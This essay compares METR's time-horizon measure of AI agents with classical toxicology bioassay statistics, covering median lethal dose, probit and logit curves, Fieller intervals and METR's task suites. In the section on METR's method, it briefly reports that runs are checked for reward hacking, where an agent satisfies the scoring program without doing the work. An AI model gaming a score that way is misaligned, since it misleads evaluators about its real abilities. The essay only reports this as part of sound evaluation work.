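# Estimating the median-success task length of AI agents with dose-response statistics

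## From the median lethal dose to the 50% horizon

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. For example, it may write code, run it, read the error message and try again. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, where length is the time a skilled human needs. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in 2025. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart of that growth circulated widely, and in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit it with helping to spur the campaign for a slowdown in AI development.

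The horizon is an estimate, and it is especially uncertain for the strongest agents. Toxicologists faced the same estimation problem about a century ago. They recorded whether animals survived different doses of a poison and wanted one number for its strength. METR records whether agents succeed at tasks that take humans anything from a second to more than a day, and wants one number for an agent's capability. Both fit an S-shaped curve to the results and read off its midpoint. Toxicologists have since developed many methods for bioassay, the measurement of a substance's strength by its effect on living things. Some of those methods might make horizon estimates more precise or their error bars more accurate. Others would probably mislead, because tasks differ from doses and repeating a task differs from testing another animal.

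### The median lethal dose

Early in the twentieth century, pharmacologists usually stated toxicity as a "minimal lethal dose". Taken literally, the phrase implies that a certain dose is just enough to kill any animal of a given species and that slightly smaller doses kill none. *The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (Trevan, 1927) showed that this was far from true. At the Wellcome Physiological Research Laboratories, Trevan injected groups of animals with different doses and plotted the share of each group that died. The curves rise gradually because the dose needed to kill an animal varies from one animal to another. For cocaine in mice, the dose that killed practically every animal was 3.85 times the dose that killed only an occasional one. For dysentery toxin in mice, the ratio was about 20. Different authors had used "minimal lethal dose" for points all along that range.

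Trevan proposed dropping the term and instead stating the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half of a large group, which he abbreviated to LD50. LD25 and LD75 are the doses that kill 25% and 75%. For cocaine, the LD50 was 0.49 milligrams per 20 grams of mouse.

Trevan chose the median partly because an experimenter can find it without mapping the whole curve. The experimenter tries a few doses, brackets the one that kills half the animals, and uses the remaining animals near that dose. He also chose it because the dose can be estimated more precisely when about half the animals die. If 15 out of 30 mice die, Trevan calculated, the dose could have been anything from 0.430 to 0.576 milligrams, allowing for three standard deviations of chance variation. The ratio between those extremes is about 1.3. If 27 out of 30 die, the ratio grows to about 1.6. If all 30 die, the experimenter learns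 only that the dose was above a certain point, and the possible error has no upper limit.

The steepness of the curve explains most of this. Where the curve is steep, a few deaths more or fewer correspond to a smaller change in dose than where it is flat. A symmetrical curve is steepest exactly at the median, which is where accounts of the LD50 often put the steepest point. Trevan's cocaine curve was lopsided and rose fastest at about 0.44 milligrams, a little below the median. He found the relative error practically constant between 20% and 60% mortality, so the median is a good point to estimate but not the single best one.

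An LD50 also depends as much on the stock of animals as on the poison. When Trevan tested the same sample of insulin on mice in several series, with convulsions as the response, one series gave a median dose more than a third higher than the others. The dose-response curve kept its shape but shifted toward higher doses. He attributed the shift mostly to the mice, which had become less susceptible for reasons he could not identify.

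Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues (2021), in *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, object that the tests now in use give no information on the dose-response relation, and that classifying chemicals by LD50 alone may therefore have little relevance. Two poisons can have the same LD50 even if, at half that dose, one kills almost nobody and the other still kills many. Similarly, two agents can have the same 50% horizon even if, on tasks half that long, one almost never fails and the other still fails often.

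### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled METR's 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Ninety-seven come from HCAST and range from a minute to around 30 hours of work in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The last seven, from RE-Bench, are machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. A program scores every attempt, and METR uses a threshold to convert continuous scores into success or failure. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes.

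To measure task lengths, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks. The professionals have no prior familiarity with the tasks, so a horizon of two hours means two hours for a capable newcomer. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

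According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its estimates, staff then run each agent six times independently on each task. Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Staff check the results for reward hacking, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the work, and correct the scores.

What METR fits to all this is a success curve. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians at Berkeley, define it as the probability p(t) that the agent succeeds at a task drawn at random from the tasks of length t. If the curve falls steadily as t grows, every success rate q corresponds to exactly one length, and that length is the q-horizon. The definition works for a curve of any falling shape. METR chose the logistic, in which the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm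 of task length grows (whether other curves do better is in dispute):

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β ln t

Here β is the slope: the larger it is, the faster success falls with length. METR picks the α and β that best match the observed successes and failures, after reducing the weight of tasks from large families so that a dozen crosswords do not count as a dozen unrelated tasks. At the 50% horizon, written h, the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, which makes ln h equal to α/β. The curve then becomes

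p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and solving for the length at which p equals q gives

q-horizon = h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

Two numbers, h and β, thus fix every horizon the agent has.

METR estimates the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, as reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the ratio of the shorter horizon to the longer is 0.097. For q = 0.8, the term (1 − q)/q is 0.25, so 0.25^(1/β) = 0.097, which gives β = ln 0.25 / ln 0.097, or about 0.6. With that slope, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. (Nguyen and Fithian take logarithms to base 2, which makes the same slope 0.41.) Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons among the agents of 2025, which gives a steeper slope of about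 0.86.

If failure takes the place of death, toxicology terms translate directly. An 80% success rate is a 20% failure rate, so the 80% horizon corresponds to the LD20.

| Toxicology | Agent evaluation | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Task length | – |
| Death | Failure | – |
| LD50 | 50% horizon | 12 hours |
| LD20 | 80% horizon | 70 minutes |
| LD1 | 99% horizon | about 20 seconds |
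| LD90 | 10% horizon | about 480 hours |

The formula gives the last two lengths even if the suite has no useful tasks near them. METR does not publish 99% horizons. It explains that measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks or a different method could change the result substantially.

A slope of 0.6 is very shallow by the standards of poisons. Trevan's smoothed cocaine curve climbs from 16% mortality at 0.4 milligrams to 79% at 0.6, and on the logistic scale that is a slope of about 7. The difference matters a great deal for precision. If the slope is known, n independent observations at a point where the success rate is p locate the logarithm of the dose with a standard error of about

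1 / (β √(n p(1 − p)))

For 30 mice tested at the median dose and a slope of 7, three standard errors come to roughly 15% in either direction, which agrees with Trevan's own figure. With a slope of 0.6, three standard errors from the same number of observations leave the horizon uncertain by a factor of about six in either direction. An evaluator would need more than a hundred times as many independent observations to match Trevan's precision. The formula also supports the preference for the median. Because p(1 − p) is largest at one half, locating the 99% success point by testing there takes about 25 times as many observations as locating the midpoint.

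METR calculates its error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap instead of that formula, because the formula assumes independent observations and METR's are correlated. The bootstrap draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task. It refits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval. Drawing families first accounts for the correlation between results in the same family. The interval describes how far the estimate might move with a new set of similar tasks, which is further than it would move if METR reran the agent on the same tasks.

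### Where the analogy strains

A toxicologist can give any mouse any dose, as Trevan did by changing the volume of solution in the syringe. An evaluator cannot adjust the length of a task in the same way, because a longer task is a different task, with its own subject and difficulties. Stringing short tasks together does not help, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. To get more observations at a particular length, an evaluator has to find or write new tasks, which may not turn out to be that length.

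Task length is also much harder to measure than a dose. Trevan chose cocaine for his demonstration partly because it is a stable crystal that is easy to weigh. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's lengths typically rest on about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks the length is an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. The fit still treats each length as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons, which widened the intervals by 14%.

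An evaluator can also rerun a task, whereas a mouse that has died can't be tested again. Trevan considered giving one animal rising doses until it died, but rejected the idea because an animal's tolerance probably changes from day to day, and because leaving enough time between doses to stop them accumulating would take impracticably long. An agent that starts each run afresh has neither problem, so METR can collect six results per task with little extra effort. But six runs at one task give less information than one run at each of six tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the gradual fall in the success curve therefore comes from differences between tasks of the same length, just as the gradual rise in Trevan's curves came from differences between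 mice. The closest counterpart to testing another animal is adding another task, which is more expensive than rerunning an existing one.

### The state of the task suites

By February 2026, METR had replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. According to its release notes, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. The longer tasks helped lower the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. The new estimate is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

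The same change of suite also shifted the estimates. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise, and thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the new estimates lie within the old intervals, so the changes are not alarming, but they resemble Trevan's problem with insulin. A horizon depends on both the agent and the suite, so comparing agents across suites is a bit like comparing poisons tested on different stocks of mice.

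Agents soon became too capable for the new suite as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called for much longer tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6 the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because the suite was nearly saturated. The problem is the same as with Trevan's group of 30 mice when all of them survived. When an agent passes almost every task, the results show that its horizon lies above some length but give very little information about how far above, so the upper end of the interval is far above the estimate while the lower end stays fairly close to it.

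On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was then using. The model's 95% interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Mythos Preview was the last agent added to the chart before METR changed its tasks again.

The replacement came on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evaluations of public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and in the rest of the title they describe those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),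 which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none useful. Longer tasks produce the failures that the old suite no longer did. They also make the results depend more on estimated task lengths, since few people will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them. Where researchers have to judge the result, the yes-or-no outcome that both kinds of curve are based on becomes partly a matter of opinion.

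## The case for a simple curve and more tasks

METR has dealt with its wide error bars mostly by writing more tasks, and has changed its statistics little since 2025. Its researchers have a good argument for this. About 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to 30 hours of human work, so the largest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite. The hierarchical bootstrap already estimates that uncertainty, and a more sophisticated curve wouldn't reduce it because it would be fitted to the same tasks.

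Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original paper, added some practical reasons for using a simple curve in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note that METR published in January 2026. METR wanted a method that readers could follow. Reproducing its results also means fitting the logistic curve about 300,000 times, mostly for the bootstrap, so a slow method would be inconvenient. The suite also has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. Kwa thinks a more flexible curve would be better in principle, and recommends one to anyone with a large enough benchmark. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was then 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

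That kind of error has little effect on the growth rate, the result METR cared about most. Horizons had risen from seconds to hours, so a twofold error in one agent's horizon hardly changes the trend line. The trend also holds with other curves. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, questioned the logistic assumption, and a METR researcher replied with a chart based on crude straight-line fits, which still showed exponential growth. Another reader had estimated success at each length by local regression and found a similar trend. The intervals were wider because local regression relies on tasks of similar length, while a logistic fit uses tasks of all lengths to locate the midpoint. The logistic fit's extra precision is useful only if the curve is roughly the right shape.

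### Eleven other curves

The estimated horizon of a single agent is more sensitive to modelling assumptions than the trend is. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), Alexander Barry of METR refitted the data in eleven other ways. Barry focused on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was the longest at the time and so depended most on the choice of curve.

Three of the eleven stay close to METR's method. One gives all agents the same slope, another caps the probability of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and the third combines that cap with an adjustment for repeated runs of the same task tending to have similar results. Two more change the shape of the curve. The Cauchy curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic, so it can accommodate failures on easy tasks without flattening in the middle. The Weibull curve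 comes from survival analysis and treats failure as an event that happens at some point during the task.

Barry also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares instead of maximum likelihood. Under maximum likelihood, the penalty for a failure is three times as large where the curve predicts 99.9% success as where it predicts 90%. Under least squares, it is only about a quarter larger, so a few surprising failures affect the whole curve less.

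The other four assume very little about the curve's shape. Local regression fits a line around each length, using half the data and giving the nearest tasks the most weight. A rolling average takes the success rate among tasks within a factor of two in length. Isotonic regression requires only that the success rate never rise as tasks get longer, and a monotone spline also requires the curve to be smooth.

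For Opus 4.6, the reasonable fits differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. They differ less for most other agents. The approximate figures below are for four of the fits, with Barry's separate adjustment for errors in task length divided out. The last column leaves out tasks that METR has made public.

| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks |
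|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 7.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 5.8 hours |
| Logistic, capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 77 minutes | 7.0 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 68 minutes | 7.5 hours |

The upper end of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is about 12 times the lower end, so a factor of 1.5 from the choice of curve looks minor. This comparison is the best evidence for METR's position. Barry concludes that the task distribution matters more than any choice in the analysis.

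I would be too quick, though, to treat the two errors as the same kind of thing.

 

Luck in the choice of tasks could push an estimate either way, whereas most of the alternative curves lower the 50% horizon of recent agents, by up to 35%. This downward shift looks more like bias. More tasks of the same lengths would not remove it, but longer tasks would help because they would constrain the curve on both sides of the midpoint. The interval is also incomplete. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that it leaves out all uncertainty about the human times, and Barry says noise in those times feels like the least certain part of the analysis.

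### The regularization mistake

A mistake in METR's own code shows how much the slope matters for strong agents. Until 3 March 2026, the code did not choose the curve with the highest likelihood. It maximized

10 × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

Statisticians often add a penalty like this, called regularization, to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it pulled every slope β towards zero, the value at which task length makes no difference. Barry saw no good reason for this. METR raised the 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible, and the 50% horizons of recent agents fell by up to 20%.

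The penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow, but the effect on the 50% horizon depended on the agent. A strong agent passes most of the suite, so its results fix the curve at short and medium lengths, and the 50% horizon then depends largely on the slope. Suppose the results fix success at 80% on 70-minute tasks. The curve then reaches 50% at nearly 19 hours with a slope of 0.5, about 12 hours with 0.6, and about eight and a half hours with 0.7. In a real fit the 80% point moves too, usually in the opposite direction, so the effect on the 50% horizon is smaller. A weak agent fails most of the suite, so its results fix the curve at lengths beyond its horizon, and a shallower slope makes the 50% horizon shorter.

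So a small error in the slope moved the most closely watched estimates by as much as a fifth, though it would hardly matter in the middle of the suite. The bootstrap could not have revealed this error, because every repetition used the same penalty.

### One slope for every agent

Barry thought it might make sense to pull the agents' slopes towards their average, though pulling them towards zero made little sense. Predictions on unseen tasks kept improving as the pull got stronger. At the limit, all agents share one slope and differ only in their horizon.

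Barry compared the shared slope with the other fits by leaving out one task family at a time. For each agent and family, Barry fitted the curve without that agent's runs on the family, predicted those runs, and scored the predictions by squared error and likelihood. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because an agent's result on a crossword puzzle of one size is a good guide to its result on the next size up. The shared slope did best on both scores, followed by local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic variants, which scored close to one another.

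The test may have slightly favoured the shared slope, because other agents' runs on the missing family could still influence it. Nguyen and Fithian removed that advantage by leaving out whole families for all 26 agents at once. The shared slope still beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. The exception was one of the three measures of how well the 50% horizon divides successes from failures, so the evidence is slightly weaker for the number METR puts on its chart.

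It may seem odd that a more restrictive statistical model predicts better, since agents presumably do differ in slope. The reason is that METR cannot measure those differences well. Suppose the true slopes of k agents vary around their average with variance τ², and each agent's estimated slope has a sampling variance of s². Using each agent's own estimate gives an average squared error of s². Using the average of all k estimates gives

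τ²(1 − 1/k) + s²/k

if the sampling errors are independent. The first term is the bias from ignoring real differences, and the second is the remaining noise, which is small when there are 20 or so agents. The average wins whenever τ² is less than s². In practice the gain is smaller, because all the agents attempt the same tasks and their errors partly coincide. If those errors have a correlation of r, the average wins only when τ² is less than s²(1 − r). The cross-validation results suggest that real differences in slope are small enough to meet even this stricter condition.

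Sharing a slope should help the strongest agents most, because their own results constrain it least. The shared slope comes largely from agents whose horizons have plenty of tasks on both sides. Trevan's insulin results are a precedent, since the curve moved from one series of mice to the next but kept its shape. For Opus 4.6, sharing the slope cuts the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 8.4. The 8.4-hour estimate would be too low if stronger agents have shallower slopes, and the suite has few tasks long enough to test that.

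Sharing a slope also has a drawback, because it makes every agent's 80% horizon the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 0.19 on Barry's figures. The fit then can't show that one agent is more dependable on short tasks than another with the same 50% horizon.

Fixing the slope also makes the horizon a restatement of the agent's score. The maximum-likelihood horizon then depends only on the agent's weighted total of successes, not on which tasks it completed. shash42 recovered METR's trend from overall accuracy alone, with the slope fixed at 0.7, and suspected that horizons add little to accuracy. Horizons do convert accuracy into a unit of time, which magnifies small differences. One commenter on the post pointed out that Opus 4.5 had roughly double GPT-5's horizon, though it scored about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%. On a suite of 170 tasks, that gap is eight or nine tasks.

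### How much a few tasks matter

In 2025 the best agents had horizons between one and four hours, and shash42 counted only 14 tasks in that range. A sample this small can distort the estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours, which suggests a 50% horizon above one hour. METR's estimate was 59 minutes because the agent failed all six tasks between two and four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures lowered the fitted curve. shash42 also warned that METR had published the topics of the tasks, so a developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

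Barry found a more extreme case by dropping the tasks whose statements and solutions are public. These make up about 15% of the suite: one of the 66 very short tasks, 28 of the 157 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench. Most agents' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Almost all of that came from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of runs on one and 100% on the other three. Barry thinks these scores are probably legitimate, and not the result of the newer model having seen the solutions. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorization. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimization problems, which is what the RE-Bench tasks are. Barry therefore sees the fall as an illustration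 of how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

That seems right, but it also weakens the claim that reasonable choices stay comfortably inside the interval. Each choice does so on its own, but when Barry combined private tasks with a rough correction for errors in task length, four different curves gave horizons between 5.2 and 5.6 hours for Opus 4.6, around the interval's lower limit of 5.3.

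### Telling agents apart

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, argued that the intervals are too wide to separate agents that plainly differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable than the original GPT-4, released 15 months earlier, yet their intervals overlap substantially. The post attributed the wide intervals to a shortage of long tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and according to the post, those results add almost nothing to the estimate. By the precision formula for a known slope, 82 tasks at 98% success provide about as much information as six or seven at 50%.

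The post predicted that METR would find Claude Mythos Preview significantly better than Opus 4.5 but not significantly better than Opus 4.6. If overlapping intervals are the test, the result was even less decisive, because the interval for Mythos Preview starts at 8.5 hours and the one for Opus 4.5 ends at about 12.

Overlap is the wrong test, however. A METR researcher who posts as LawrenceC replied that the uncertainty comes largely from the task suite, which all agents share, so differences between agents are generally significant. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy long tasks, every strong agent's horizon goes up together and the ranking survives. Suppose two agents' log horizons have the same standard error s, and their errors have a correlation of r. The standard error of the difference is then

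s√(2(1 − r))

If two agents' intervals each extend a factor of two either way and their errors are independent, one horizon must be about 2.7 times the other for the difference to be significant. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, a ratio of about 1.6 is enough.

Neither LawrenceC nor Kwa gives a figure for the correlation, and they describe its effect differently. Kwa says only that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller". The correlation cannot be recovered from METR's published intervals, because the bootstrap discards it by resampling tasks separately for each agent. Using the same resampled tasks for both agents, and recording the ratio of their horizons each time, would give a proper interval for the comparison without new tasks. That interval might still be wide at the top of the range, because Opus 4.6's lead over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came largely from those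 four RE-Bench problems, and a strength specific to one agent does not cancel out in the comparison.

LawrenceC accepted the complaint about long tasks, and described the true horizon of Opus 4.6 as beyond what the suite could accurately measure.

### What longer tasks bought

The change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 suggests that new tasks help most when the existing suite has few tasks hard enough to challenge an agent. The interval for Opus 4.5 became 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. This is roughly what one would expect if precision grows with the square root of the number of tasks of eight hours or more, since that number roughly doubled, which implies a narrowing of about a third. The interval for GPT-5 did not narrow, and its upper end was 4.1 times its lower end both before and after the change.

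By the same rule, an interval of a factor of 1.5 either way for Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours, would take about three times as many long tasks again, or around a hundred.

New tasks can also change the trend that METR considers its most robust result. Among agents released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 when METR changed the suite. The new figure is just within the old interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR notes, that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of theirs, so this agreement is less reassuring than it would be if all the tasks were new.

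Long tasks are also slow to make. According to one reply to the *bigger boat* post, the human times for HCAST and RE-Bench took several researcher-years to collect and are still incomplete. According to the same reply, building and timing tasks will probably get exponentially harder as tasks get longer, until horizons in their original form are no longer worth maintaining. METR and the research group Epoch AI had already tried one shortcut by building MirrorCode, in which agents reimplement existing programs. One of these is a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Epoch believes would take an engineer weeks, and Opus 4.6 reimplemented it on its own. LawrenceC reported that the MirrorCode tasks were less representative than those already in the suite, and that agents seemed to have partly saturated them before development was finished.

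## The case for classical bioassay analysis

Long tasks take years to build, so METR also needs to get as much as it can from the results it already has. Those results have the form of a quantal assay, an experiment in which every trial has one of two outcomes. Toxicologists had a standard analysis for such experiments by the middle of the twentieth century, and *Probit Analysis* (Finney, 1952) explained it for biologists with little statistical training. The analysis includes a dose-response curve, an interval for the median that accounts for uncertainty in the slope, and a correction for animals that would have died without any poison.

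METR already uses a version of the curve. The argument for adding the interval and the correction is that strong agents face too few long tasks to estimate the slope precisely, and their occasional failures on trivial tasks distort it. The classical formulas assume independent observations, so METR's correlated runs would need wider intervals than the formulas give, but the logic is easier to follow without that complication.

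### Tolerances, probits and logits

Finney starts from a single animal. Under fixed conditions each animal has a tolerance: a smaller dose leaves it alive and a larger one kills it. Tolerances vary across the population. If f is their distribution, the share of animals that a dose D kills is the share whose tolerance lies below D:

P(D) = ∫ f(λ) dλ, from 0 to D

The S-shaped curve is therefore a running total of tolerances, and the LD50 is the median tolerance.

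Bliss (1935), in *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve*, assumed that the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A log dose x then kills a share Φ((x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. To get a probit, Bliss converted the share killed into the number of standard deviations from the mean that it implies, and added 5 to avoid negative numbers. If 38 out of 40 beetles die, the dose is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean and the probit is 6.645. If 20 die, the probit is 5. If the assumption holds, probits plotted against log dose fall on a straight line with slope 1/σ, and in most of the cases toxicologists had tried, they fell fairly close to one. A batch with no survivors has an infinite probit, but Bliss warned against leaving it out, because the fitted line would then predict too many survivors.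 In an appendix, the statistician R. A. Fisher explained how to include such batches.

With agents, it is mostly the tasks that vary. Each task has an effective length that may differ from its measured length, and an agent tends to fail when the effective length exceeds the agent's horizon. At a slope of 0.6, one standard deviation in the ratio of effective to measured length is a factor of about 17. The corresponding factor for Trevan's mice and cocaine was about 1.3.

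METR uses the logit model, which replaces the normal distribution with the logistic. *Application of the logistic function to bio-assay* (Berkson, 1944) found that the logistic fitted seven published examples somewhat better. Finney saw no theoretical reason to think it closer to the truth, and thought only very large experiments could tell the two apart. Arithmetic supports the second point, since a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.70/β never differs from the logistic by more than one percentage point. Where the logistic gives success rates of 60% and 80%, the normal gives about 59% and 79%. Bliss had already remarked that two such curves were "experimentally inseparable" between kills of 15% and 85%.

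Switching from logit to probit should therefore barely change the 50% horizon of an agent with plenty of results on both sides of it. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the matching normal curve puts the 80% horizon at 65 minutes, compared with 70 for the logistic curve. The choice matters more when the 50% horizon is longer than most of the tasks tested. Suppose the results show success rates of 90% on 18-minute tasks and 80% on 70-minute tasks, and nothing else is known. The logistic curve through those points reaches 50% at 12 hours, and the normal curve reaches it at nearly 16.

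### An interval for a ratio

Let x be the base-2 logarithm of task length, so that one unit is one doubling, and let the fitted log-odds of success be a − bx. The 50% horizon is then at x = a/b, which is a ratio of two estimates. If the estimate of the slope b could easily have been close to zero, a/b could have taken almost any value.

E. C. Fieller, who worked on insulin assays, found a way to get an interval without dividing one uncertain number by another. Pick a candidate horizon θ. If θ is the true horizon, a − bθ should be zero apart from sampling error, and the variance of that error is

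Var(a) − 2θ Cov(a, b) + θ² Var(b)

The 95% interval contains every θ that this test does not reject, which means every θ for which

(a − bθ)² ≤ z² [Var(a) − 2θ Cov(a, b) + θ² Var(b)]

with z = 1.96. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic in θ, and the coefficient of θ² is b² − z² Var(b), or b²(1 − g), where

g = z² Var(b) / b²

The square root of g is the slope's margin of error divided by the slope. When g is below 1, the quadratic opens upward and the acceptable values of θ form a finite interval. When g is above 1, the slope does not differ significantly from zero, the quadratic opens downward, and the acceptable values are unbounded.

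The limits are simpler if length is measured from the centre of the data, the point where errors in the curve's height and errors in its slope are uncorrelated. Let c be the log-odds of success at the centre and u = c/b the number of doublings from there to the horizon. Fieller's limits for u are then

[u ± (z/b) √((1 − g) Var(c) + u² Var(b))] / (1 − g)

Setting g to zero in this formula gives the delta method, the usual textbook approximation. It treats the ratio as approximately linear in the two estimates and produces an interval symmetric around the estimated ratio.

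The table shows how the interval changes with the standard error of the slope. It uses the 12-hour horizon and the slope of 0.41 per doubling from the worked example for Claude Opus 4.6. It assumes that the data are centred on 90-minute tasks, three doublings below the horizon, where the fitted success rate is 77%, and that the log-odds there have a standard error of 0.2.

| Standard error of slope | g | Fieller interval | Delta-method interval |
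|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.15 | 5.3 to 56 hours | 4.3 to 34 hours |
| 0.15 | 0.51 | 4.4 to 2,700 hours | 2.3 to 61 hours |
| 0.21 | 1.01 | 3.8 hours upward, with no limit | 1.3 to 107 hours |

With a standard error of 0.08, the Fieller interval is of a familiar kind, though longer on the upper side, and not far from METR's bootstrap interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. With 0.15 it is so lopsided that its upper end is more than a year of full-time work. With 0.21 it has no upper end. (Strictly, the set then also includes lengths more than 760 doublings below 90 minutes, which would require success to rise with length.)

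The lower end hardly moves, from 5.3 hours to 3.8, because it depends on parts of the curve where there are plenty of results. But the delta-method interval, with a standard error of 0.21, starts at 1.3 hours. It therefore includes a horizon of 90 minutes, even though the agent succeeds on about 77% of 90-minute tasks, a figure accurate to within a few percentage points. The delta method sets both the lower and upper limits too low.

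Toxicologists seldom see anything so extreme, because their curves are steep and they can choose their doses freely. When Finney analysed a test of the insecticide rotenone on aphids, g was 0.048, and the exact and approximate limits were practically identical. In a test of ethylene oxide on grain weevils, the batches varied more than chance would explain, and g rose to 0.333 after Finney allowed for this. The approximate interval for the LD50 was 15.3 to 19.6 milligrams per litre, and the exact interval was 14.4 to 19.5.

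### Borrowing a slope

The shared slope that did best in cross-validation can also reduce g without new tasks. Toxicologists similarly use a shared slope to compare two poisons. If both have the same slope, one is stronger than the other by the same factor at every mortality rate. This factor is called the relative potency. After finding no sign that their slopes differed, Finney fitted parallel lines to rotenone, to a concentrate of the related poison deguelin, and to a mixture of the two. Rotenone was 2.70 times as toxic as the concentrate, with limits of 2.26 and 3.21, and g was only 0.024.

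In the 12-hour example, if pooling reduced the standard error of the slope to 0.03, the Fieller interval would shrink to between 6 and 26 hours. This large gain depends on agents having the same slope, or nearly so. If their true slopes vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07, the relevant standard error returns to roughly 0.08 and the interval to about 5 to 56 hours. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits for quotients, tested common methods by simulation and found that the zero-variance method can produce intervals that are much too narrow. An evaluator who treats a pooled slope as exact could make the same kind of error.

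### Other intervals and their coverage

To compute a profile-likelihood interval, also called a likelihood-ratio interval, the analyst fixes each candidate horizon in turn, finds the slope that fits best, and keeps the candidate if twice the loss in log-likelihood is no more than 3.84. Unlike Fieller's method, this does not require the estimates of a and b to be normally distributed, an assumption that is doubtful in small samples.

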